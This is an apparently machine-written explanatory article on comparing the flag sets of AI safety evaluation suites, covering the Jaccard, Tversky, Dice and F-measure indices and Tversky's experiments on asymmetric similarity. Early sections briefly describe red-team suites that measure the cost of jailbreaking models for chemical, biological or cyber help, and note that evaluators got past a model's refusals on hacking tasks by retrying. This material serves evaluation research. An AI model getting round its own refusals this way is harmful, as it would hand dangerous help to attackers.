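# Overlap between AI safety evaluation suites: the Jaccard index, Tversky's asymmetric index, and when unequal weights are justified

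## What does it mean for two safety evaluation suites to agree?

Developers, auditors and governments rarely rely on a single test to check AI systems for dangerous or unwanted behaviour. An evaluation suite is a fixed set of tests, or a defined testing procedure, together with the rule that decides what counts as a failure. Two suites run on the same model each produce a list of failures, and the lists usually differ. Set overlap indices measure how closely the lists match. The best known, the Jaccard index, treats the two suites alike. The Tversky index, named after the psychologist Amos Tversky, can give more weight to failures found only by one suite than to those found only by the other. Whether unequal weights make sense depends a good deal on what the lists contain and how the testers drew them up.

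*What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) defines a suite as a collection of evaluations that helps someone make a particular decision about risk. The definition should also include the rule for what counts as a failure, because the same tests produce a different list of failures under a different rule.

### Capability suites and red-team suites

A dangerous-capability suite measures what a model can do. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026, draws on a suite of 96 narrow hacking tasks in areas such as reverse engineering and cryptography. The institute used 70 of them so that it could compare new models with older ones. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could solve 18 of the 70, while eight require at least ten years in the field.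 Each model got five attempts at each task.

A red-team suite measures what an attacker can make a model do. FAR.AI, a research organisation, launched one in July 2026. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions to find out how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each one reliably. Jailbreaking here means getting past a model's safeguards to obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

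Singapore AISI's international guidance, the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), covers automated tests, which it describes as largely capability evaluations, and leaves red-team testing out of scope. Red teams test a model's refusals, whereas capability evaluators try to get past them because a refusal hides the skill they want to measure. For example, when the model DeepSeek V4-Pro declined some of UK AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals with a few repeat attempts.

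*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) places capability suites and red-team suites on a single path to misuse. The model has to know something hazardous, the attacker has to get past its defences, and the output then has to be usable. A model may know a great deal and still refuse, so a capability suite and a red-team suite can return very different lists for the same model and both be correct.

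### From results to flag sets

A flag is a suite's finding that a particular failure is present, and a suite's flag set is everything it flags. "Failure" here includes showing a dangerous capability, so a capability suite raises a flag when the model solves a hacking task, just as a red-team suite raises one when the model gives in to an attack.

Testers have to choose a unit before they can list the members of a set, which could be single test items, types of behaviour or whole models. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives an example from the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. The card reports a harmful response on 4 of 328 prompts. But the testers sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card omits the number of harmful responses. The flag set therefore has 4 members if the unit is a prompt, but somewhere between 4 and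 20 if it is a response. Counting is even harder when attacks adapt to the model's replies. In Kaur's view, an expert who sends a hundred probes, each shaped by the last answer, has run only one trial.

Coarse units make suites look alike. *Workerville* (2026), a benchmark of 210 tasks for AI agents, sorts possible deviations into nine failure modes, and one task can involve several of them. Two large suites that report results by these failure modes would probably share most of them even if they had no task in common. If the units are whole models, the sets become tiny. FAR.AI's leaderboard has four models, which allow only 16 possible sets of flagged models.

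Pass/fail rules are easiest to check when they depend on the state of the computer after the run. In one task from *OSGuard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate a computer, the agent has to clear YouTube entries from a browsing history in which the testers have planted other entries. A run passes only if the agent finishes the job and the other entries remain. When a run fails, the evaluator identifies the safety condition that the agent violated, which is almost a flag.

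Other suites need a judge, which is a person, program or model that decides whether a response counts as a failure. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, the judge's standard in red-teaming comes from the threat model, which describes the system, its weak points and the people who might exploit them. Two red teams with different threat models can reach different verdicts on the same response.

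When testers run a task several times, they must also choose what success rate counts as a flag. UK AISI reports average success rates over five attempts, which need a cut-off before they can be turned into flags. In a worked example, Gekker and colleagues set the cut-off at code that spreads through a network and causes damage 10% of the time. The choice of cut-off can matter more than the choice of tasks. Suppose a model solves a certain kind of task on 30% of attempts, independently each time. If one success in five attempts is enough for a flag, the chance of a flag is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If a flag requires at least three successes, the chance is about 16%. Two testers who applied these different rules to the same runs would disagree on about two thirds of such tasks.

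How broken runs are treated can change a flag set. *ShellBench* (2026) covers 53,100 runs of AI agents on 100 everyday tasks, and 8,340 of the runs failed a safety criterion. In 711 runs, 1.3% of the total, the agent failed every criterion of its task, and the benchmark classes these as runs that left no files. Those runs account for all the failures on 170 of the 362 safety criteria. A flag set that lists failed criteria therefore loses 170 items if we decide that an agent that produced nothing has not behaved unsafely.

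Comparing two suites' flag sets requires item-level records, because summary figures don't show which items each suite flagged. Red teams often publish an attack success rate, which *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) defines as the fraction of attacks judged successful in eliciting undesirable behaviour. Two suites can both have a rate of 10% without a single failure in common. CSET found in a survey of 23 tools and related resources that some red-teaming tools produce full logs of prompts and responses. Most published reports, however, lead with the summary numbers.

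### The two-by-two table

Suppose suites A and B test the same model, and we compare the types of behaviour they flag, such as "passes on a stored password when an email asks for it". Suite A flags 40 types, suite B flags 200, and they have 30 in common.

| | B flags it | B does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags it | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| A does not flag it | 170 | left open | |
| Total | 200 | | |

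Together, the suites flag 210 different behaviours. They share 30, which is 75% of A's 40 flags but only 15% of B's 200, so the match looks good relative to A and poor relative to B. A symmetric score has to combine these two percentages into one number.

The open cell holds the behaviours that neither suite flagged. Its size depends on the candidate pool, which is all the behaviours a suite could have flagged. The cell would hold 40 behaviours if both suites drew on a pool of 250, and 9,790 if the pool were 10,000. We would interpret 30 shared flags rather differently in the second case.

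The pool also matters for the 170 behaviours that only B flagged. The suites disagree about one of these behaviours only if A tested for it and found nothing. If A covers only hacking and B covers hacking, privacy and fraud, most of the 170 could lie outside A's pool, and the suites would not disagree about those. The same applies to the 10 that only A flagged. The counts don't show which behaviours were tested by both suites, so interpreting them requires knowing what each suite could have flagged.

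Suites are easiest to compare when they use the same categories and grading. MLCommons, an industry consortium, built its AILuminate Jailbreak Benchmark on the hazard taxonomy and grading logic of its existing AILuminate benchmark and added adversarial prompts, so findings from both fall into the same categories. Suites from different organisations rarely share both categories and grading. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, reports that organisations use different protocols, threat models, attempt budgets and judges.

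### Why people ask about agreement

A developer who pays to run both suites may want to drop one. In the example, dropping A would lose 10 behaviours and dropping B would lose 170. Some overlap is useful, though. Gekker and colleagues recommend it inside a suite because tests rest on hidden assumptions about how a model will approach a problem. A capable model can fail one test for an odd reason, or a weaker model can pass one by luck, and a second test of the same skill acts as a check. That argument seems to apply to a pair of suites too, at least where their designs differ enough that they would not go wrong in the same way.

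An auditor is more likely to be checking whether a new suite finds what an established one finds. The two suites then have different roles, and a failure that the new suite misses is a different problem from an extra one that it reports. The extra one could be a false alarm or a real failure that the established suite missed.

Regulators face this question because they may receive results from several suites at once. Under the EU's code of practice for AI models, as CSET explains, providers must evaluate each risk they identify, for example through benchmarks, red teaming and human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people do something). Jin and colleagues argue that a regulator cannot simply combine results from separate benchmarks, because the models, protocols and scales all differ. Comparing flag sets avoids the difference in scales, since a flag is either present or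 absent, but it doesn't resolve the differences in models and protocols.

A regulator may also want to know how much to infer when a model produces no harmful output on one suite. Kaur's arithmetic gives a starting point. If the suite has 520 prompts, as the widely used AdvBench set does, the model's true rate of harmful output on prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model with a true rate of 1 in 100 would pass all 520 prompts only 0.5% of the time. At 1 in 1,000, it would pass them all 59% of the time, so passing is weak evidence that harms that rare are absent. These figures assume that the prompts are roughly independent, and they don't apply to kinds of prompt that the suite leaves out.

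Comparing a suite with a second one helps with that last gap. If suite B has repeatedly flagged behaviours that suite A tested for and missed, and B's flags have held up when checked, a result from A that shows no problems should not reassure anyone about those behaviours.

### Agreement on failures and agreement on rankings

Studies of agreement between benchmarks often measure whether two benchmarks rank models in the same order. This is different from overlap, and either can occur without the other.

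Two suites can rank models identically even if their flag sets have no overlap. This happens if suite A flags 10, 20 and 30 behaviours on three models, and suite B flags the same number on each model but none of the behaviours that A flagged. Two suites can also rank models in opposite orders when their flag sets are almost the same. If the suites share 95 flags on each of two models, X and Y, but A flags one extra behaviour on X and B flags one extra on Y, then A ranks X as the worse model and B ranks Y as the worse.

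Li, Fung and colleagues (2026), in *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents*, measured how closely benchmarks agree when they rank models. They ran twelve models on four benchmarks and got a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale from 0 (no agreement between rankings) to 1 (identical rankings). The four benchmarks covered three categories of risk, so some of the disagreement may come from models that do well in one category and badly in another. Kendall's W does not show whether any two of the benchmarks caught the same failures in the same model.

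*Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild* (2025), which covers language-model benchmarks in general, also measures overlap in content. It estimates how similar two benchmarks' questions are in meaning, drawing equal-sized samples from each 1,000 times so that differences in size do not bias the result. It again measures overlap in performance by the rank correlation between models' scores. Two suites could contain similar questions and rank models in the same order, yet still flag different behaviours in the model a developer is about to release.

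No published study appears to have applied the asymmetric Tversky index to the flag sets of AI safety suites. In the nearest use, from software security, *Vexed by VEX tools* (2025) compares seven scanners that look for known vulnerabilities in packaged software and reports what it calls a Tversky index. But its formula divides the number of findings that all the tools share by the number that at least one of them reports. This is the Jaccard index extended to more than two sets, and it treats every scanner alike. The case for unequal weights therefore has to rely on the mathematics, related evidence on safety evaluations, and fields with more experience of asymmetric comparison.

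## How are the Jaccard and Tversky indices calculated?

### The Jaccard index

The Jaccard index is the number of failures that both suites flag, divided by the number that at least one of them flags. In the example above, suites A and B both flag 30 of the 210 failures that at least one of them flags, so their index is 30/210, or 0.14. It would be 0 if they flagged no failures in common and 1 if they flagged exactly the same ones.

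If neither suite flags anything, the formula gives 0/0, so the value has to be set by convention. *A note on the triangle inequality for the Jaccard distance* (Kosub, 2016) sets the index to 1 in that case. This is sensible for two empty lists, but it also counts two suites too weak to find anything as agreeing perfectly. Anyone who averages the index over several models should state how they treated such cases.

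Several people proposed this ratio independently. The first seems to have been Grove Karl Gilbert, a geologist at the US Geological Survey, in 1884, during a dispute about tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) recounts that J. P. Finley had reported that over 95% of his experimental forecasts for the central and eastern United States were correct. *Finley Tornados*, a page from the Australian weather and climate research centre CAWCR, gives the counts for his 2,803 forecasts. He predicted a tornado 100 times and was right 28 times, and he missed another 23 tornadoes. The remaining 2,680 were correct forecasts of no tornado, which account for nearly all of his 96.6% accuracy. A forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 98.2% of the time.

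Gilbert's ratio leaves out the 2,680 cases in which Finley correctly predicted no tornado. It divides his 28 correct tornado predictions by the 123 cases in which he predicted a tornado or one occurred, which gives 23%. A forecaster who never predicts a tornado scores 0 because he has no correct tornado predictions.

The botanist Paul Jaccard used the same ratio in 1901 to compare the plants of different areas in the Alps and the Jura, and T. T. Tanimoto arrived at it again in a 1958 IBM report. Meteorologists call it the critical success index or threat score, chemists call it the Tanimoto similarity, and computer vision researchers call it intersection over union.

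### The failures that neither suite flags

The Jaccard index, the Tversky index and the other overlap scores below all leave out the behaviours that neither A nor B flags, just as they leave out Finley's 2,680 quiet days. The Jaccard index for A and B is therefore 0.14 whether the candidate pool holds 250 behaviours or 10,000. The share of the pool on which the two suites agree, which counts those behaviours, would be 28% with the small pool and 98% with the large one.

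Leaving these behaviours out is convenient when nobody knows how many there are. For tornado warnings, nobody can say how many times forecasters correctly issued no warning (Glahn, 2005), but the critical success index can be calculated from just the hit rate and the false alarm ratio. Open-ended red-teaming is similar, since there is no complete list of the failures a red team could have found. There is another reason in *information retrieval*, the study of search systems. *Selecting a classification performance measure* (2024) points out that a search engine shouldn't get a better score just because the collection contains a huge number of irrelevant documents that it correctly left out.

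But sometimes the negatives matter. *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023) gives the example of cancer screening, where it matters to healthy patients that the test clears them. Similarly, a developer may want to know whether a second suite confirms that certain dangerous behaviours are absent, which no overlap score can show. We also need the size of the pool to work out how much overlap to expect by chance.

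### Tversky's ratio model

The Jaccard index treats a failure that only A flags just like one that only B flags. Tversky (1977), in *Features of Similarity*, proposed a more flexible way to compare two objects, each described by a set of features. His reasons were psychological, but the formula works for any two sets. The paper's main formula, the contrast model, starts from the shared features and subtracts weighted amounts for the features that only one object has. Tversky also gave a version that uses division, so that the result lies between 0 and 1. He called it the ratio model, and it is now better known as the Tversky index. For flag sets it is:

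S(A,B) = s / (s + αu + βv)

Here A is the suite we are scoring and B is the suite we compare it with. They share s flags, while u is the number that only A raises and v is the number that only B raises. The weights α and β can be zero or any positive number. The weight α controls how much A's score drops for flags that only A raises, and β controls how much it drops for flags that only B raises.

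With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the score for A against B is 30/(30 + 8 + 34) = 30/72, or 0.42. If we score B against A with the same weights, B's 170 unique flags get the larger weight, and the score falls to 30/(30 + 136 + 2) = 30/168, or 0.18. If we also swap the weights, the score is 0.42 again. As Tversky noted, the two scores are equal if the weights are equal or the two sets are the same size.

The weights are easy to swap by mistake because sources label the two sets differently. In Tversky's paper, α applies to what only the first set contains, and Abydos' *Tversky index*, a module in a software library for comparing text, applies α the same way. But encyclopedia entries sometimes call the first set the prototype and the second the variant, while Tversky's first object is usually the variant. Readers who go by these labels would apply α to the flags unique to the reference suite, which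 is the opposite of the convention here.

*Interpolating between the Jaccard distance and an analogue of the normalized information distance* (Kjos-Hanssen, 2021) studies a symmetric variant of Tversky's index that Jiménez, Becerra and Gelbukh proposed in 2013. The variant uses α and β differently from Tversky's formula. Its α divides the weight between the smaller and the larger of the two counts of unique flags, and its β scales the total. Setting α = 0.5 and β = 2 in the variant gives the Jaccard index, which is 0.14 for our two suites. The same values give 0.08 in Tversky's formula, so a published score is hard to interpret without its formula.

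The formula also allows flags to have different weights. Tversky weighted each feature by its prominence, and testers could use severity instead. Suppose that ten of the 30 shared flags are severe and count five times as much as the others. The shared total rises from 30 to 70 and the combined total from 210 to 250, so the Jaccard index rises from 0.14 to 0.28. A tester can use severity weights, which apply to individual failures, together with α and β, which apply to the suites.

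Kosub also covers a version of the Jaccard index for quantities, which would let testers compare success rates without choosing a cut-off for flagging a behaviour. For each behaviour, we take the lower and the higher of the two suites' rates, then divide the sum of the lower rates by the sum of the higher rates. If A elicits a behaviour on 60% of attempts and B on 40%, that behaviour adds 0.4 to the numerator and 0.6 to the denominator.

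### Special cases

Several familiar measures are Tversky indices with particular weights.

- **Jaccard index (α = β = 1).** The denominator is s + u + v, the number of failures that at least one suite flags. The score is 0.14.
- **Dice coefficient (α = β = 0.5).** The denominator is s + u/2 + v/2, which is the average size of the two flag sets. Here that average is 120, so the score is 30/120, or 0.25.
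- **Containment of A in B (α = 1, β = 0).** The denominator is s + u, the number of flags A raises. The score is 30/40, or 0.75.
- **Containment of B in A (α = 0, β = 1).** The denominator is s + v, the number of flags B raises. The score is 30/200, or 0.15.

If B is the reference suite, the containment of A in B is A's precision, and the containment of B in A is A's recall. Here, 75% of what A flags is also in B, but this overlap makes up only 15% of B.

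When the two weights add up to 1, the denominator is a weighted average of the two set sizes. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, the denominator is 0.8 × 40 + 0.2 × 200 = 72, as before. You can use this to check a score quickly when a paper gives only the totals and the number of shared flags.

The overlap coefficient divides the number of shared flags by the size of the smaller set, so it always equals the higher of the two containments, which is 0.75 for A and B. It looks similar to a Tversky index, but it isn't one with fixed weights. As Kjos-Hanssen points out, it equals 1 whenever one set contains the other. A suite that raised a single flag would score 1 against B if B raised that flag too, despite missing B's other 199.

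### The F-measure

People who evaluate search engines have long used what amounts to the Tversky index. They compare the documents a system retrieves with the documents that are relevant, and they want one number that combines precision and recall. Van Rijsbergen (1979), in *Information Retrieval*, derived a measure of effectiveness for this purpose. He called it E, and lower values are better. The F-measure is 1 − E. If P is precision and R is recall, then:

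F = 1 / (w/P + (1 − w)/R), where w = 1/(1 + b²)

The number b is how much more the user cares about recall than about precision. It is usually written as β, but it is not the β in Tversky's formula.

To see the connection, treat A as the retrieved documents and B as the relevant ones. Then 1/P = (s + u)/s and 1/R = (s + v)/s. Substituting these into the formula gives:

F = s / (s + wu + (1 − w)v)

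The F-score with parameter b is the Tversky index with weights α = 1/(1 + b²) on the scored suite's unique flags and β = b²/(1 + b²) on the reference suite's. When b = 1, both weights are 0.5, so the F1 score equals the Dice coefficient. A scores 0.42 when b = 0.5 (α = 0.8, β = 0.2) and 0.18 when b = 2 (α = 0.2, β = 0.8).

The weights in an F-measure always add up to 1, so the Jaccard index is not an F-measure. But Van Rijsbergen showed that rescaling the components of E yields a measure that Heine had recommended, 1 − 1/(1/P + 1/R − 1), which equals one minus the Jaccard index. For A, Heine's measure is 1 − 1/(1.33 + 6.67 − 1), or 0.86.

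The name F-measure appears to be an accident. According to Christen and colleagues, the organisers of a 1992 conference on extracting information from text took the F from a different function in van Rijsbergen's book.

The parameter b is also easy to misread. Van Rijsbergen defines it through the point at which a user would accept a small loss of precision for an equal gain in recall. In his formula, this happens when recall is b times precision, although his book prints the ratio inverted. When precision and recall are equal, a small gain in recall is worth b² times as much as the same gain in precision. So an auditor who chooses b = 2 because recall seems twice as important makes each missed flag count four times as much as each extra one. Choosing α and β directly seems simpler.

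Christen and colleagues question F's use of the harmonic mean. Van Rijsbergen justified it by assuming that users will sacrifice less and less precision for each further gain in recall. The geometric mean also fits that assumption, and it would give A a score of 0.34 instead of 0.25. They also show that F1, which nominally weights precision and recall equally, can be rewritten as an ordinary weighted average whose weights depend on the results. For A, recall gets five sixths of the weight and precision one sixth, because recall is so much lower.

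They recommend reporting precision and recall alongside any F-measure. In one of their examples, a classifier with precision 0.94 and recall 0.65 has the same F1, 0.77, as one with precision 0.65 and recall 0.93. Reports of overlap between safety suites should likewise include the two containments, which take up little space and let readers calculate the Tversky index for any weights.

### When different weights change the order

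The Jaccard index and the Dice coefficient give different numbers but always rank pairs of suites in the same order. If J is the Jaccard index, the Dice coefficient is 2J/(1 + J), which rises whenever J rises. We can check the formula by writing J as s/(s + u + v). Then 1 + J is (2s + u + v)/(s + u + v), and dividing 2J by it gives 2s/(2s + u + v), the Dice coefficient. For A and B, J is 1/7, so the Dice coefficient is (2/7)/(8/7) = 0.25.

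In *F∗*, Hand, Christen and Kirielle (2020) propose converting the F1 score, F, to F/(2 − F), which is the Jaccard index, because the result is easier to interpret. The Jaccard index is the share of items in at least one of the two sets that are in both, whereas F1 has no such interpretation as a share.

The Jaccard index and the Dice coefficient rank single comparisons in the same order, but they can rank averages differently. Suppose one pair of suites has a Jaccard index of 1 on one model and 0 on another, while a second pair has 0.45 on both. The first pair has the higher average Jaccard index (0.5 against 0.45), but the second has the higher average Dice coefficient (0.62 against 0.5).

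Unequal weights can change the ranking of suites even in a single comparison. For example, another suite, C, might flag 300 behaviours and share 100 of them with B. The table shows the scores for A and C against B.

| Measure | α | β | A against B | C against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaccard | 1 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Dice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Tversky, extra flags weigh more | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
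| Tversky, missed flags weigh more | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.18 | 0.45 |
| Precision | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With equal weights, C scores higher than A because it finds far more of what B finds. A scores higher when extra flags are weighted heavily enough, because C raises 200 flags that B does not. The two suites tie when α, the weight on extra flags, is 2.8 times β, the weight on missed ones. An auditor who can't say whether extra flags are more or less than 2.8 times as bad as missed ones can't say which suite matches B better, so reporting the tie point might be more honest than choosing a weight.

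Only the ratio of the weights affects how Tversky's index ranks pairs of suites. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by s gives 1/(1 + (αu + βv)/s). Doubling both weights doubles (αu + βv)/s for every pair, which changes the scores but not their order. Weights of 4 and 1 therefore give the same ranking as weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

### Similarity scores and distances

An organisation with dozens of suites may want to group similar ones or find the one closest to a new suite. Many methods for this rely on a distance, or metric. A metric is zero only when two things are identical, is the same in both directions, and satisfies the triangle inequality, which means a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. Bădică and Bădică (2026), in *On the Triangle Inequality for the Jaccard Distance in Arbitrary Lattices*, explain that search and clustering algorithms use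 the triangle inequality to skip comparisons whose outcome they can bound in advance.

One minus the Jaccard index is a distance metric. If the Jaccard index is 0.8 for suites A and C and 0.7 for suites B and C, the distances are 0.2 and 0.3. Without comparing A and B directly, we know that the distance between them is at most 0.5, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.5.

The Jaccard distance satisfies the triangle inequality, which means that the distance between suites A and B is never more than the distance from A to C plus the distance from C to B. Levandowsky and Winter gave an early proof in 1971, and Gilbert shortened it in 1972. The shorter proof counts the failures that at least one of the three suites flags. The distance between A and B is at most the share of these failures that A and B do not both flag. On each failure that A and B do not both flag, C gives a different verdict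 from A or from B. The distance from A to C is at least the share on which A and C differ, and the same holds for C and B, so these two distances add up to at least the distance between A and B. Kosub's proofs show that the result still holds when each failure has its own severity weight.

The Dice coefficient fails this test, even though it ranks pairs in the same order as the Jaccard index. Suppose one suite flags only data theft, another flags only fraud, and a combined suite flags both. One minus the Dice coefficient is 1 between the theft and fraud suites, but 1/3 between either of them and the combined suite. The two distances to the combined suite add up to 2/3, which is less than the direct distance of 1. With one minus the Jaccard index, those two distances are 1/2 each, so they add up to exactly the direct distance of 1 and the inequality holds.

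Kjos-Hanssen proved that one minus the Tversky index is a metric only if α and β are equal and at least 1. The Jaccard index, with both weights equal to 1, has the smallest weights that qualify. For weights between 0 and 1, he cites Gragera and Suppakitpaisarn's result that the distance between two sets can be up to ½(1 + √(1/(αβ))) times the sum of their distances to a third set, which violates the triangle inequality. This factor is 1.5 for the Dice coefficient and 1.75 for weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and it grows without limit as either weight approaches zero.

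Containment, where one weight is zero, therefore doesn't guarantee that B covers any of A, even when a third suite D contains all of A and B contains most of D. Suppose D has 1,000 flags, including all 40 of A's, and B raises 960 of D's flags. B then contains 96% of D, but the 40 flags it misses could be exactly A's 40, in which case B covers none of what A finds.

Unequal weights always break symmetry, but the triangle inequality can still hold. *Set-Difference Range Queries* (2013) notes that Tversky dissimilarity can lack either property or both, depending on the weights. If α and β are both at least 1, the triangle inequality holds even when they differ. An auditor who wants extra flags to count four times as much as missed ones could therefore use weights of 4 and 1 instead of 0.8 and 0.2. This keeps the ranking the same and makes chains of comparisons give valid bounds again, but the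 score is no longer an F-measure, and A's score against B falls from 0.42 to 0.125.

The loss of symmetry is mostly a practical nuisance. Twenty suites form 190 pairs, and an asymmetric index needs two scores for each pair, or 380 in all. Standard clustering programs take one number per pair. Averaging the two scores would give them that number, but it would lose the difference that the unequal weights were meant to measure.

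## Why did Tversky make similarity asymmetric?

Unequal weights give up symmetry and often the triangle inequality. Tversky accepted this because he thought people's judgments of similarity lack both properties. Most psychologists at the time represented objects as points in space and treated similarity as closeness, which requires both. Tversky borrowed a counterexample to the triangle inequality from William James. Jamaica is similar to Cuba in location, and Cuba was similar to Russia in politics, but Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all.

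### Subject and referent

Tversky's argument against symmetry starts from how people talk. In a statement like "a is like b", a is the subject and b is the referent, and speakers usually choose the more prominent thing as the referent. They say that a portrait resembles a person or that an ellipse is like a circle, and seldom the reverse. Swapping the two can change the meaning. "A man is like a tree" suggests that people have roots, while "a tree is like a man" suggests that trees have a life history.

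Tversky explained this with what he called the focusing hypothesis. People concentrate on the subject of a comparison, so the subject's distinctive features reduce the similarity more than the referent's do. The formula represents this by making α greater than β.

Suppose a student can think of 10 features that North Korea and China share, 5 that only North Korea has and 20 that only China has. With α = 0.8 and β = 0.2, the ratio formula gives 10/(10 + 4 + 4), or 0.56, for the similarity of North Korea to China. It gives 10/(10 + 16 + 1), or 0.37, for the similarity of China to North Korea. The second score is lower because China has more features of its own, and they count for more when China is the subject. By the same reasoning, a variant should seem more like its prototype than the prototype seems like the variant.

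Counting features simplifies Tversky's model, which weights each feature by its salience. An object's prominence is the total salience of its features. Familiarity, frequency and good form add to salience, so a simple but well-formed figure can be more prominent than a complicated, messy one.

### The contrast model and the ratio model

The North Korea scores above come from the ratio model. The contrast model uses subtraction instead:

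S(a,b) = θs − αu − βv

The letters s, u and v mean the same as in the ratio model, except that they measure total salience instead of counting flags. The extra weight θ controls how much the shared features matter. If θ = 1 and the other weights stay the same, North Korea scores 10 − 4 − 4 = 2 against China, and China scores 10 − 16 − 1 = −7 against North Korea. The scores have no upper or lower limit, and zero has no special meaning, just as zero degrees Celsius doesn't mean an absence of temperature.

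Both models give the same direction of asymmetry, but they can rank two pairs of suites differently. Suppose one pair shares 5 flags and each suite raises 1 of its own, while another pair shares 50 and each suite raises 30 of its own. With the same weights as before, the contrast model gives 4 for the first pair and 20 for the second, while the ratio model gives 0.83 and 0.63. The rankings differ because the contrast score increases with the number of shared flags, even when the proportions stay the same, and the ratio score depends only on the proportions.

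Tversky also proved that if people's similarity orderings satisfy five assumptions, some version of the contrast model reproduces those orderings. The most important assumption is independence. Roughly, suppose two pairs differ in their shared features and in the subject's distinctive features, but have the same distinctive features on the referent's side. Changing those referent features equally in both pairs should not change which pair is more similar.

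The ratio model violates this assumption. Suppose one comparison has 2 shared flags and 1 unique to suite A, and another has 3 shared flags and 2 unique to A. If suite B has no unique flags in either, the Jaccard index is 2/3 for the first and 3/5 for the second. If B has 10 unique flags in both, the scores are 2/13 and 3/15, so the second now ranks higher. Tversky's theorem therefore does not support the index now named after him. He presented the ratio model only as another form worth investigating.

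### The experiments

Tversky and his colleague Itamar Gati tested the asymmetry using 21 pairs of countries, one more prominent than the other. They asked 69 Israeli students which of two phrases they preferred for each pair. In all 21 cases, most students preferred the phrase with the less prominent country as its subject. For example, 66 of the 69 preferred "North Korea is similar to Red China" to the reverse.

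A preference for one phrase does not show that the similarity itself differs, so they also collected ratings. Two groups of 77 students rated the similarity of the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the order of the countries reversed between the groups. Average ratings were significantly higher when the more prominent country was the referent (t(20) = 2.92, p < .01). Two further groups of 23 rated how different the countries were. As the theory predicts, a prominent country was judged to differ more from a less prominent one than the reverse. An experiment with 16 pairs of geometric figures and two groups of 67 students gave similar results to the country ratings.

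Tversky gives the test statistics for the country ratings but not how many points the ratings differed by. A t of 2.92 over 21 pairs means the average difference was about 0.64 of the standard deviation across pairs, which is small enough to allow exceptions. Aguilar and Medin (1999) report in *Asymmetries of comparison* that the predicted difference appeared in only 15 of the 21 pairs.

In another experiment, Tversky and Yoav Cohen measured how often people confused letters instead of asking for ratings. They flashed two block letters on a noisy screen, one after the other, for about a millisecond each, and 32 people pressed a key to indicate whether the letters were the same. One letter, known in advance, served as the standard, and the other varied. Some letters contained others, as E contains F. Tversky treated the containing letter as the more prominent and the standard as the referent.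 People wrongly answered "same" 17.1% of the time when the standard contained the variable letter, and 12.4% when the variable letter contained the standard (t(31) = 4.41, p < .001).

This design rules out one alternative explanation. If people have to name the letter they saw, they may mistake F for E more often than E for F simply because they like to answer "E". Here they answer only "same" or "different", so they have no letter to favour.

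Tversky also reanalysed older data on Morse code. In 1957 Ernst Rothkopf had played pairs of signals to 598 people and asked whether the signals in each pair were the same. People confused the signals more often when the shorter one came first, particularly if the longer signal contained the shorter one. Myron Wish's 1967 study, which used patterns of three tones, gave a similar result.

| Data | Comparisons | More "same" answers with the shorter signal first | More with the longer signal first | Equal | Average difference (percentage points) |
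|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rothkopf, signals of different length | 555 | 336 | 181 | 38 | 3.3 |
| Rothkopf, one signal contained in the other | 195 | 128 | 55 | 12 | 4.7 |
| Wish, signals of different length | 386 | 241 | 117 | 28 | 5.9 |

These data show an asymmetry, but they don't test the focusing hypothesis. Neither study had a standard, so the design didn't determine which signal was the subject and which was the referent. Tversky acknowledged this. He assumed that α exceeds β and that longer signals are more prominent, and inferred from the results that the first signal must be the subject. If the asymmetry had been reversed, he could have concluded that the second signal was the subject.

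The rating effect has proved hard to reproduce. Aguilar and Medin asked 84 American students to rate pairs of animals and countries on a 9-point scale. When the list contained only animals and countries, the average for the animals was 4.88 in both directions, and the averages for the countries were 5.48 and 5.39. A second experiment, with 261 students and 30 varied pairs, also found no reliable asymmetry. Their groups were smaller than Tversky's, so they could have missed a small effect. They did find an asymmetry when each person rated both directions of a comparison back to back. Ratings averaged 4.22 with the prominent item as the referent and 3.97 with it as the subject. But seeing the two versions together may prompt people to look for a difference.

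The letter experiment is better evidence than the ratings, since it had a clear standard and measured errors instead of opinions. But Tversky wrote that similarity seems to be symmetric in many contexts, and that symmetry is a useful approximation in many others.

### Bias towards particular items

In 1991 the psychologist Robert Nosofsky argued that asymmetric data often reflect properties of the individual items, and that the similarity between them can still be symmetric. He drew on Eric Holman's 1979 model, which adds a symmetric similarity to two biases, one depending only on the first item and the other only on the second. An item might have a large bias because people see it often or regard it as typical. North Korea could then seem more similar to China than the reverse because China has a large bias, whatever features the two countries have.

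The two explanations are mathematically close. If the salience of a set of features is the sum of the salience of its members, the contrast model can take this form:

θs − αu − βv = (θ + α + β)s − α(s + u) − β(s + v)

The first term on the right depends only on what the two items share, so it is the same in both directions. The second term depends only on the subject's total salience, and the third only on the referent's. The contrast model is therefore a special case of Holman's, so Holman's model fits any asymmetry that the contrast model fits.

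To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change an item's bias while leaving its features alone. *Rating the similarity of simple perceptual stimuli* (2002) reports an experiment of this kind, in which showing one member of each pair of simple stimuli more often than the other was enough to produce predictable asymmetries. This fits Nosofsky's view well, although Tversky could reply that he had already listed frequency and familiarity among the sources of salience.

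Auditors who have used an established safety suite for years may find that a new suite reminds them of the established one more than the reverse. If this impression comes from the auditors' familiarity with the established suite, a score for how well two flag sets match should exclude it.

### What a comparison tells the listener

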